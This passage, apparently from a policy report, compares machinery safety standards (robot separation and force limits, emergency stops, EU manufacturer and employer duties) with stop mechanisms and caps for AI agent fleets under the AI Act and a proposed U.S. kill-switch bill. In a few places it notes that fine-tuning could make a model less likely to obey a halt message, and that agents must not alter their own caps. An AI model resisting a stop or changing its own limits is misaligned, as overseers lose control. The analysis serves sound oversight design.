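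ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new Part 2, does not use the term "collaborative robot". Its introduction explains that only the application can be collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surrounding equipment. Van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the American version of the standard made the same change.

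The same reasoning applies to AI models. A model that can only read a calendar may be harmless, but the same model could empty a bank account if it were allowed to make payments. The EU AI Act partly follows this approach because it classifies many systems by their use, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress uses the model's development cost.

### How far away the robot must stay

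Speed and separation monitoring uses a formula similar to the one for positioning a light curtain, but it also has to allow for the robot's own movement. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as:

S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

- S<sub>p</sub> is the protective separation distance, the closest the robot and the person may come while the robot is moving.
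- S<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- S<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S<sub>s</sub> is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far part of the body can intrude before the sensor detects it.
- Z<sub>d</sub> and Z<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Designers must assume this speed unless they monitor the person's actual speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The robot moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds.

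- The worker covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes.
- It covers another ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres while braking.

These add up to 0.89 metres. With 80 millimetres for intrusion and 20 millimetres for position errors, the robot must start to stop when the worker is 0.99 metres away. If it held its speed for most of the braking time, it could travel almost 0.3 metres while braking, so the integrator should use a measured stopping distance.

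Slowing down lets the robot work closer to people. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it stops in 0.15 seconds. The distance it must keep from a worker falls from 0.89 metres to about 0.49, mostly because the worker has less time to walk towards it. The formula was guidance in 2016, but the 2025 edition puts it in a binding annex.

### How hard the robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting allows contact, so standards writers had to decide how much is acceptable. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, described the problem as deciding which injuries are minor enough to have negligible consequences. The standards writers chose a cautious criterion, the point at which pressure starts to hurt.

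The University of Mainz measured the pressure at which people start to feel pain, in a project for the German accident insurers that ended in October 2014. Researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, holding each person still in a test frame and slowly increasing the pressure until it became painful. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* explains that standards writers can derive limits from the distribution of the results. The force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 draw on this work.

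*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports a later experiment on 40 men, also at 29 places on the body. Its results give a rough idea of the values, but they are not the limits in the standard.

| Measurement | Average at the most sensitive place | Average at the least sensitive place |
|---|---|---|
| Force at which pain began | 23.7 N | 106.9 N |
| Greatest force the men could bear | 90.4 N | 429.7 N |
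| Pressure at which pain began | 22.2 N/cm² | 113.1 N/cm² |
| Greatest pressure the men could bear | 100.3 N/cm² | 529 N/cm² |

People differed widely. The lowest average force, 23.7 newtons, had a spread of 16.7 newtons on either side.

A robot controller needs a speed limit as well as a force limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive one by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. When the robot hits, part of its energy of motion compresses the tissue, and the force is greatest when the tissue is most compressed. The highest safe speed is

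v = F ÷ √(k × m), where m = m<sub>R</sub> × m<sub>H</sub> ÷ (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>).

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m<sub>R</sub> and m<sub>H</sub> are the effective masses of the robot and the body part in the impact. ISO/TS 15066 counts the robot's load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so a robot with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 10 kilograms. A forearm counts as 2 kilograms, which gives m ≈ 1.67 kilograms. With an illustrative force limit of 200 newtons and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, the robot may move at up to 0.77 metres per second.

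The limit is lower if the robot can trap the arm against a table. The standard allows at least twice as much force for a brief knock as for sustained pressure, so in this example the limit for a trapped arm would be 100 newtons and the maximum speed 0.39 metres per second. But a trapped arm cannot recoil, and Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should treat it as immovable, which would lower the safe speed to 0.16 metres per second.

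### Criticism of the contact limits

Some of the evidence behind the limits is weak. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes most of them as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to change in future editions, but it kept them in the 2025 edition.

The Mainz tests also used slow pressure, while a moving robot usually strikes first and presses afterwards. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) later tested impacts directly in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, measuring collisions at 15 places on the bodies of 90 Korean men. Tests on men alone are a poor basis for limits that must protect everyone. The study assumed that pain begins before even a mild injury does, which is also the assumption behind using pain as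 a limit. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* adds that the pain threshold depends on body mass and on the size of the contact surface.

The simple estimate of the robot's mass can be wrong because the mass behind a blow depends on the arm's position. Zanella and colleagues report that the estimate is often too high, which slows the robot needlessly, but too low in some positions, which permits a dangerous speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) finds that the basic method lets heavy robots exceed the force limits.

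Companies usually set one constant robot speed, low enough to be safe in the worst collision possible at a workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. The robot therefore works slowly even when nobody is near. Some researchers would switch between force limiting and distance monitoring as people come and go. Hartmann and colleagues expect distance monitoring or an ordinary fence to remain the better choice for fast work.

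The 2025 edition requires integrators to measure forces and pressures in applications that allow contact, although the table of limits is still formally guidance. Hartmann and colleagues expect the measuring equipment and paperwork to raise costs even for simple installations. The expense is justified where contact is likely, because a small change such as a narrower gripper can make a harmless bump painful.

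### The emergency stop remains

Limiting speed and force did not remove the emergency stop. ISO/TS 15066 required that a person in the shared workspace have a means of escape, either by stopping the robot with a single action or through a clear way out. The specification still required emergency stop devices to comply with ISO 13850, and the 2025 edition has its own clause on the emergency stop.

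Continuous limits on the robot's speed and force took over routine protection from the fence and the gate interlock. A worker fitting hinges relies on these limits all day and may never press the emergency stop button. The button remains the backup, for example if a door slips out of the gripper.

The limits also depend on automatic stopping. If the control system detects a failure in one of its safety-related parts, the robot must stop, and it may resume only after someone outside the shared workspace deliberately restarts it. ISO/TS 15066 also requires password protection or similar security for the safety settings, and an identifier that reveals any change to them.

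### Four caps for a fleet of agents

The wholesaler's purchasing agents could work under similar limits. They can place 2,400 faulty orders in the 60 seconds a person might take to stop them. Without a spending limit, one of those orders could cost a million euros. A cap of €50 an order would limit the loss in that minute to 2,400 × €50 = €120,000. If the wholesaler also cut the agents' combined rate from 40 orders a second to 4, the maximum loss would fall to €12,000.

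| Cap | Example | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | €50 an order | An agent splitting one large purchase into many small ones |
| Rate | 4 orders a second for the whole fleet | A single order or deletion that does all the harm at once |
| Permissions | Agents may buy office supplies but may not delete files | Misuse of permitted actions |
| Reach | Ten groups of 40 agents, each with its own suppliers and price data | A fault in the model that all ten groups use |

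Limiting how many agents an error can affect can save as much as the lower rate without slowing legitimate purchasing. If a price error affects only one of the ten groups of 40 agents, that group places 4 faulty orders a second and the loss is again €12,000. The saving disappears if all ten groups get their prices from the same faulty source.

A fixed rate cap has the same drawback as a robot that always moves slowly. The wholesaler could instead copy distance monitoring and let the rate depend on how much of the day's budget is left:

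highest rate = remaining budget ÷ (€50 × 60 seconds).

The fleet of agents may place 40 orders a second when €120,000 is left, but only 4 a second when €12,000 is left. Staff therefore always have at least 60 seconds to react before the money runs out.

As with a robot's safety settings, the agents must not be able to change their own caps. The block on outgoing orders can enforce the spending and rate limits. Unlike the throttling in H.R. 9917, the caps should be on all the time.

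Caps could also determine how reliable the stop has to be. Class I robots are allowed to have less reliable safety functions because they can do less harm. An agent that can spend at most €100 a day could likewise have a simpler stop than one that can spend €1 million.

### Harms without a unit

The comparison works well for purchasing because most of the harm can be measured in euros. But €50 worth of the wrong chemical may be more dangerous than €5,000 worth of unwanted paper.

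Many other AI harms have no agreed unit. A recruitment system might wrongly reject 100 applicants, and an assistant might email one patient's medical record to a stranger. Counting these errors does not show which harm is worse or how many such errors are tolerable. Harm is even harder to measure when an AI system gives thousands of people slightly biased advice, because each answer might seem acceptable by itself.

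The robot limits also depended on judgment as well as measurement. Standards writers had to choose a cautious criterion, the onset of pain, before researchers could measure it, and they published limits that they expected to revise. AI rules could follow the same order for harms that people can count, such as deleted files or disclosed records. An inspector can test whether a system obeys a cap of ten deletions an hour, even if ten is not the ideal number.

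The Mainz researchers also had the advantage that human tissue responds to a given force in much the same way whichever robot applies it, so one table of limits can cover many machines. AI regulators lack this advantage because the harm from disclosing 100 records, for example, depends on what they contain and who receives them. Where drafters cannot defend a numerical limit, they should rely more on permissions. A rule that an agent may not send medical records outside the hospital does not require anyone to decide how many leaked records are acceptable.

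## Dividing stop duties between manufacturer and employer, developer and user

A manufacturer can sell a factory a press with a good emergency stop that fails five years later because dust has jammed the button. The manufacturer isn't there to clean the button, and the factory didn't design the press's circuits. EU law therefore gives them separate duties.

### What the manufacturer and the employer must do

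Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must design and build the press, including its emergency stop, to meet the requirements of Annex III. It must also assess the press against those requirements, write the technical documentation and supply instructions. The manufacturer takes responsibility for the press's compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity.

The employer's duties come from the European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), known as the Work Equipment Directive, which replaced a directive of 1989. It reaches employers through national laws, which may be stricter. The employer must:

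- choose equipment that suits the work and the hazards of the particular workplace;
- maintain it at the required level of safety throughout its working life;
- have competent people inspect it after installation if its safety depends on the installation, periodically if wear could make it dangerous, and again after events such as accidents, modifications or long periods out of use;
- train workers to use it and tell them about foreseeable abnormal situations.

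Annex I of the Directive sets minimum requirements for the equipment itself. All work equipment needs a normal stop control, and it needs an emergency stop "where appropriate", "depending on the hazards the equipment presents and its normal stopping time". Annex I does not mention latching or resetting the emergency stop, both of which the Regulation covers.

The short version matters most for old machines. Equipment that workers first received after 31 December 1992 must comply with the EU product law that applies to it, and Annex I covers only what that law does not. Equipment already in use by that date had to meet Annex I within four years. The owner of a press built in 1985 might therefore have had to add an emergency stop by the end of 1996, though not necessarily one as good as a new press would have.

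The EU AI Act treats older products more leniently. Recital 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply may keep selling the same model without meeting them until its design changes significantly. A recruitment system without a stop button could therefore stay on sale for years.

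### One press, from sale to a failed stop

Suppose a factory buys a press in March 2027. In 2032 an operator hits the emergency stop and the die keeps moving. Who is responsible depends on why the stop failed.

| Cause | Who answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The design had one contactor where the risk required two, and it welded shut | Manufacturer | The press did not meet Annex III when it went on sale |
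| Metal dust jammed the button, and nobody had inspected it for three years | Employer | Duty to maintain and inspect |
| The operator pressed the button on the wrong machine because nobody had explained which was which | Employer | Duty to inform and train |
| The factory's electrician bypassed the stop circuit to end false stops | Employer | Duty to keep the press at the required level and inspect it after a modification |

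The duties overlap in the first case because the employer must obtain equipment that complies with product law. A buyer cannot easily see that a contactor is missing, so the outcome depends largely on how national law treats an employer who bought the press in good faith. A later section covers cases in which authorities blamed the employer.

A manufacturer with reason to believe that the design is at fault must immediately correct the design, withdraw the press from sale or recall the presses already sold. If the fault endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities. But it must first learn of the failure, and the Directive requires the employer only to keep inspection results available to the authorities, not to send them to the manufacturer.

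### How a user becomes a manufacturer

A factory that changes a press can take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, this happens after a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change with three features:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The danger calls either for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

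Suppose the gate in the fence is 0.7 metres from the die, and opening it stops the press in 0.4 seconds. Someone walking in at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time, so the press stops before they reach the die. The factory then installs software that closes the die faster than the manufacturer planned, and the press now needs 0.5 seconds to stop. The same person covers 0.8 metres in that time and could reach the moving die. The factory now has to add a lock to the gate and connect it to the safety controls, so installing the software is a substantial modification.

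The factory must then assess and document the press, and declare on its sole responsibility that the press conforms. But under European Commission guidance cited by Schnurr (2026) in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a modifier need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

Replacing a worn emergency stop button with an identical one would not be a substantial modification. The employer must still make sure the new button works.

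Joining machines together can also create a new manufacturer. The Regulation treats several machines as one if someone arranges and controls them to work "as an integral whole". The press, its robot and a conveyor under common control would qualify. Each machine's maker is responsible for its own product. Whoever joins the machines, often a specialist integrator, is responsible for the line, including stop controls that halt neighbouring machines where necessary. A factory that joins the machines for its own use is the line's manufacturer.

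If a later modification affects only the robot's safety, the modifier takes on the manufacturer's duties for the robot alone. The risk assessment has to show that the rest of the line is unaffected, which would be difficult if the change altered how the robot responds to the press's stop signal.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems similarly. Under Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the "stop" button or similar procedure in Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties.

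| Task | Machinery | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Design the stop | Manufacturer | Provider, who may leave some oversight measures to the deployer |
| Prepare people to use it | Employer trains workers | Deployer assigns overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
| Check that it still works | Employer inspects the equipment | No express duty on the deployer to test it |
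| React to danger | Employer maintains or repairs the equipment | Deployer suspends use and informs the provider or distributor and the authority |

The requirement that overseers have authority is valuable because a personnel officer who needs a director's approval to halt a recruitment system might lose a day, even with a good stop button. The duty to suspend use is clear, and applies when the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions.

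A weakness of Article 26 is that it requires nothing comparable to the periodic inspection of a press unless the provider's instructions call for it. Deployers must monitor the system according to those instructions, so a careful provider can ask for a monthly stop drill.

The provider may also leave the stop to the deployer, for example by telling an employer to block the recruitment system's web address. According to DIN, the draft standard on human oversight has a clause on such measures, with headings on when providers may use them and on "limitations on residual risk". A strict limit would keep providers from using the instructions to pass a serious danger on to their customers. The draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, so a deployer may find little in it about keeping a stop in working order.

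For AI safety systems in machinery, the European Union's 2026 amendment instead requires the Commission to write the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. The duties of an employer whose press uses AI to detect people will therefore come from the Work Equipment Directive, and they include inspection.

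A deployer can become a provider, much as a factory can become a manufacturer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Unlike in machinery law, the change does not have to create a need for new guards.

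The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the new provider technical access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use from the start. A company that ignored such a restriction would have to supply a working stop for software it might not be able to inspect.

### Four companies behind one fleet

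The wholesaler's 400 purchasing agents might depend on four companies, each of which can stop something different. One trains the model, another hosts it, a third builds the agents, and the wholesaler uses them.

| Company | What it can stop | What it cannot stop or see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Further releases of the model, and the hosted service if its contract lets it withdraw the model | Individual orders |
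| Host | Inference for one customer or for all of them | Orders already in the queue |
| Agent builder | The agent program, if the builder kept remote access | Orders already with suppliers |
| Wholesaler | Outgoing orders and its agents' credentials | The same fault at other companies |

Suppose the agent builder has 50 customers with fleets of this size, and a faulty update makes every fleet buy unwanted goods. Together the fleets place 50 × 40 = 2,000 faulty orders a second. The wholesaler's stop ends only 2% of these, so the builder or the host has to act. But if the fault is in the wholesaler's own price data and the builder stops every customer's fleet, it halts 49 fleets that are working properly.

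Each company should use its own stop at once, without having to wait for another's permission, and then warn the others. If the wholesaler needed 10 minutes to reach the agent builder, and the builder needed another 10 to reach the host, the wholesaler's fleet could place 20 × 60 × 40 = 48,000 orders in the meantime.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not cover purchasing, but they would apply if the agents screened job applicants. The company that turned a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool would be the provider, and the wholesaler would be the deployer. The provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help it needs to comply. A supplier could promise in that agreement to stop inference on request, although the Act does not mention such a promise.

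Schnurr describes a harder case, in which a general-purpose agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody chose to give it. For example, a wholesaler's AI office assistant might begin ranking applicants while helping to fill a vacancy. The Act's rule on changing a system's purpose was written for deliberate choices and fits this case badly, so it would be unclear who had to supply the stop.

### Downloads, fine-tuning and remote control

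A press maker also loses control of a press when it sells it, but it can recall the press if it proves dangerous. The Machinery Regulation makes recalls easier by requiring each business in the supply chain to keep records for ten years of whom it bought from and sold to. No such records exist for copied model weights.

The duty to stop a downloaded model therefore has to fall on whoever runs it. The developer can still warn users and publish a corrected version. The European Union's 2026 amendment takes a similar approach in its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Under Recital 12, corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system, and more monitoring is expected where the provider keeps "effective control", for instance through a web interface.

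Fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further on new examples, can make the modifier the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as one third of the computing effort used to train the original. If that training took €90 million of computing power, the modifier would have to spend about €30 million at the same prices to reach the threshold.

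An agent builder might spend €30,000 or only €30 on fine-tuning a model, and either could make it less likely to stop when it receives a halt message. The amount of computing used is a poor guide to whether a change affects the stop. The test for high-risk systems is better because it counts even a cheap change if it affects compliance. A drafter could require anyone who fine-tunes a model to repeat the stop tests, whatever the change cost.

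Machine makers rarely kept control of a press after selling it, but the developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time. This makes a fast, central stop possible, but it also means a customer can lose a system it depends on without doing anything wrong, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

Remote updates can also make a stop less reliable even when the stop itself has not changed. If the developer replaces the model behind the purchasing agents, the new version may word its orders differently, and the wholesaler's trained monitor may no longer detect faulty ones. The developer should announce such changes early enough for customers to repeat their tests.

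The developer should be able to stop the agents, but only the wholesaler should be able to restart them, because a distant developer cannot know whether the wholesaler's staff have cleared the queue.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress, could cover three of these four companies. The developer would qualify if it hosted its own model. A separate host could qualify too. The agent builder could qualify because the bill includes companies that operate a system incorporating the model. Each would also have to offer the model to others and meet the $500 million revenue threshold.

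The wholesaler would have no duties. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected the high threshold to ease concerns that the bill would reach "the everyday deployer". Some customers are already asking AI vendors to include similar stop provisions in their contracts. Such provisions would help a wholesaler whose vendor is too small for the bill to cover.

The definition also appears to omit a company that uses a powerful model only internally, because the company does not offer the model to anyone. If a company already qualifies through another product, the shutdown duty may cover its unreleased models too, because the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". The bill should state explicitly whether it covers unreleased models, since a model can cause harm before its release.

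A developer that only publishes weights probably also falls outside the bill, unless a download counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. When updating the definitions, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider how companies make weights available, and so might extend the bill to these developers.

### Gaps between the parties and local knowledge

Schnurr uses a hospital example to argue that divided duties leave gaps. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The provider of the first system issues a routine update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

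Each provider can reasonably believe that its product is in order. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a model supplier with many customers may be unable to see how they use the model. Schnurr's cases are hypothetical, and the project behind the paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how regulators divide these duties. But the gap follows from how the duties are written, and the hospital example does not depend on unusual technology.

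The same example supports giving the stop to the user. The hospital is best placed to notice that nurses are finding deteriorating patients before the alarm sounds. It also knows whether the ward has enough staff to watch patients if the system stops. A provider that shut the alarm down remotely at 3 a.m. could leave patients with no monitoring. Employers have similar knowledge about machines, which is why the Work Equipment Directive requires them to consider the conditions of their own workplace.

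Users' local knowledge is a good reason to let them decide when to stop, but it isn't enough for checking how several companies' products work together. Machinery law assigns that check to whoever joins the machines into a line. An AI rule could likewise require the company that connects the model, the agents and the outside accounts to test that the stop works across all of them. For the purchasing fleet, that company would be the agent builder, or the wholesaler if it connected the parts itself.

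This rule would not cover connections that the agents make themselves, for example if a purchasing agent finds a new haulage company online and gives that company's agent a task. The wholesaler could prevent this by limiting its agents to approved partners that have agreed to accept cancellations.

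## Certifying software and self-learning safety components

The camera at the car-door press uses a neural network to spot people and stop the machine. If the press maker buys this program from a software company instead of writing it, the European Union's Machinery Regulation treats the software company as a manufacturer that must assess its own product, even if the company has never built a machine. If the program can learn, an outside examiner may have to assess it too.

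### When software counts as a safety component

Article 3(3) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation extends the term "safety component" to digital components, including software. A component has to meet four conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Its maker places it on the market independently.
- Its failure or malfunction would endanger people.
- The machine could work without it, or with a normal component in its place.

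The camera program meets the last condition because the press could still form doors with the camera switched off, but the program that times the press's stroke does not, because the press cannot work without it.

The second condition excludes a program that the press maker writes and delivers inside its own press. The program must still meet the safety requirements in Annex III, but as part of the press and under the press's declaration of conformity. The same code could count as a product in its own right if it were sold separately.

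Annex II lists examples of safety components, including emergency stop devices and "software ensuring safety functions". Self-evolving components that use machine learning have a separate entry. The list is only indicative, so a program can qualify without appearing on it.

The Regulation exempts spare parts that the original manufacturer supplies to replace identical components. A replacement button easily qualifies, but a new version of the camera program probably does not, because it differs from the old one.

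### Who has to assess the product

Manufacturers assess most machinery products themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions. Some of these need a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| Product | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button sold separately | Not listed | The manufacturer |
| Conventional safety software | Not listed, unless it belongs to another category | The manufacturer |
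| Safety PLC, or a device that detects people | Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving safety component that uses machine learning | Part A | A notified body |
| Machine with such a system built in | Part A, for that system only | A notified body for the system; the usual procedure for the rest |

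Under Part A, the maker chooses one of three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines one example of the product, and the maker then ensures that later units match it. In the second, the body approves and monitors the maker's whole quality system. In the third, it examines every unit, which suits a one-off production line better than a mass-produced camera.

A press maker who buys a certified camera does not need a second certificate just because the camera is part of a press. The maker still has to install the camera far enough from the die, since the certificate covers only the camera.

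Certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire but do not cover the new AI requirements. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), makers can obtain a supplementary certificate for AI safety alone. The Commission was also reviewing about 670 existing standards and planned to restrict the listing of any that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

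### What a maker of a self-evolving machine has to prove

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains five requirements that matter most for machines that learn. Two of them, on safety limits and software versions, apply to every machine. The other three apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic designed for "varying levels of autonomy". The section has no test methods, so manufacturers have to decide for themselves what evidence to produce.

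#### Staying within the task and the movement space

The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If the press's robot learns faster paths for its arm, the maker could place a simple, fixed program between the learned controller and the motors to stop the arm when it nears the boundary of that space. If the arm travels 0.25 metres while stopping, the program must begin the stop at least 0.25 metres before the boundary.

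A tester could drive the arm toward each side of the boundary at full speed, with its heaviest load, and measure where it stops. The result would not depend on what the controller had learned, so it would still be valid after more training.

The robot's task is harder to test than its space because a task has no physical boundary to measure. The robot could stay inside its space and still push a sheet into the press while the die was closing. The maker would need a list of permitted actions, the conditions for each, and a fixed program that blocks any other action.

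#### Keeping learned changes away from safety limits

A machine's learning must not change the limits of its safety functions in a way that could create a hazard. To protect a speed limit, the manufacturer can store it in memory that the learning program cannot write to, then compare the value before and after a learning phase.

What a safety camera counts as a person depends on millions of weights, and any further training may change the result. If the camera keeps learning after sale and workers often dismiss alarms caused by a low trolley, it might learn to ignore low shapes, including a kneeling worker. Comparing the weights before and after training would not help, because training is meant to change them. The maker would have to repeat all the detection tests after every round of learning, so it would be much easier to freeze the weights before sale.

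#### One year of decision records

A software-based safety system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the data must be. A camera system that runs continuously and checks 25 images a second makes about 788 million decisions a year. Storing every image at 100 kilobytes each would take about 79 terabytes, while a 100-byte record of each decision would take about 79 gigabytes.

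The notes would show when the camera stopped the press, but if it missed a person, they would say only "nobody present", so an investigator needs the images to check for misses. A maker could keep every image for a few days and save those around a stop or an accident for the full year, though an authority might not accept this as complete. To prove that the records are useful, the maker could run saved images through the same software version and check that it reaches the same decisions.

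The records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this clause gives an injured worker no right to see them.

#### Five years of software versions

The machine must also log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after sale, and keep the log for five years from the upload. This is the easiest requirement to test. The examiner loads a new version, checks that a log entry appears and tries to delete the entry.

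The record of the software's decisions is kept for less time than the version log, which can be a problem when an incident is reported late. If a worker reports two years after an incident that the camera missed them, the log will show which version was running, but the record of its decisions may be gone.

#### Correction at all times

The Regulation requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety, but does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly. An engineer can change one line of an ordinary program, but nobody can find and edit the weights that make the network miss kneeling workers. Retraining and retesting the network might take weeks.

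The maker should therefore be able to show a correction that does not involve retraining, such as returning to an earlier version, slowing the press or replacing the camera with a fence. A drill would show how long each takes. The press should stay stopped until one of them is in place.

#### Source code without an explanation

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the maker's technical documentation must now include the source code of safety software. The Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language so that humans can understand it. Reading the code helps an examiner check a conventional stop program, but would not show whether a neural network recognises a kneeling worker.

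While legislators were still negotiating the Regulation, KAN's *Sichere Maschinen* (2021) warned that designers of such systems often could not explain the systems' behaviour satisfactorily, even afterwards. An examiner therefore has to rely on tests, training data and fixed limits around the network, and the source code adds little.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Most machine-learning models in use are frozen, meaning the developer fixes the weights before release and they do not change during operation. Lawyers and testing companies disagree about whether such a model has "self-evolving behaviour", a term the Regulation does not define.

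In *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, Launer and Karrasch (2026), lawyers at Osborne Clarke, exclude a system that has finished training and no longer develops. They give no reasons for this reading. The testing company Intertek (2025) disagrees, arguing that a trained network's behaviour evolved during training and that regulators care about the resulting unpredictability, regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek cites no authority for its reading and sells AI assurance, so it would gain from wider testing.

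The wording mostly supports Launer and Karrasch, because neither recital 12 nor recital 32 describes a camera whose model weights never change. Recital 12 describes machines that can "learn to perform new actions", and recital 32 concerns risks that arise during a product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour.

The legislators' reasons for outside assessment also support requiring it for frozen networks, which no longer learn. Recital 54 cites the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of self-evolving systems. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is just as hard to interpret as one that is still learning.

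Recital 55 could support either side. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition because it cannot learn any further, but it arguably fails the second because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

The narrow reading is more natural, but its result is odd. Section 1.2.1 gives manufacturers a strong reason to freeze any model that performs a safety function. If freezing also removes the model from Part A, outside assessment will apply to very few products.

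The dispute may make little difference at first for the camera at the press. Devices that detect people are in Part B, and few existing standards are likely to cover a neural network, so the maker would probably need a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters more for a learned component outside Part B, such as a network that detects a failing brake by its sound and stops the press. Under the narrow reading, the maker could assess that component without a notified body.

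Neither reading deals well with regular updates. A maker might release a new version each month, and the machine's behaviour could then change twelve times a year even if no version learned from use. A better definition would cover any safety function whose behaviour comes from training data, and would require a new assessment when a new version could behave differently in a way that affects safety.

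The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that should address the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the editorial group had not fully agreed on its text about AI safety functions. The Commission's expert group approved four other chapters on 5 November, including one on cybersecurity that covers the five-year version log. The full guide, which will not bind courts or authorities, was due by the end of the year, weeks before the Regulation applies on 20 January 2027.

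### Moving the AI Act's requirements into machinery law

Before July 2026, a learned safety component in a press was due to fall under two sets of requirements. The Machinery Regulation would cover it as part of a machine. The AI Act would cover it directly as a high-risk system, because machinery law was in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Article 14 and its "stop" button, does not apply directly to products in that section. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

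It has to do so through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission writes under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. These rules must ensure that the "relevant requirements" of the AI Act "are reflected", including those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would need to send them the final text by the start of April 2028, and manufacturers would need it earlier to redesign their products.

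Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. The draft standard on human oversight could therefore help a manufacturer of presses once the Commission lists it.

#### Two stop clauses in one annex

If the Commission carries over Article 14(4)(e), the AI stop will be in the same annex as the emergency stop. The emergency stop halts the press, but the AI stop would interrupt the learned component, which in this example is the camera that protects people from the press.

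Stopping only the camera would make the press more dangerous. Section 1.2.1 already requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command", so interrupting the camera should also stop the press. But the emergency stop should leave the camera running so that it can still detect someone in the danger zone before a restart. The delegated act could avoid confusion by stating both rules.

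It should also preserve the stronger wording of the emergency stop clause. The emergency stop must be available at all times, while Article 14 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". If the Commission copied both into Annex III without explaining how they relate, a manufacturer might argue that the weaker duty was enough for the learned part of a machine.

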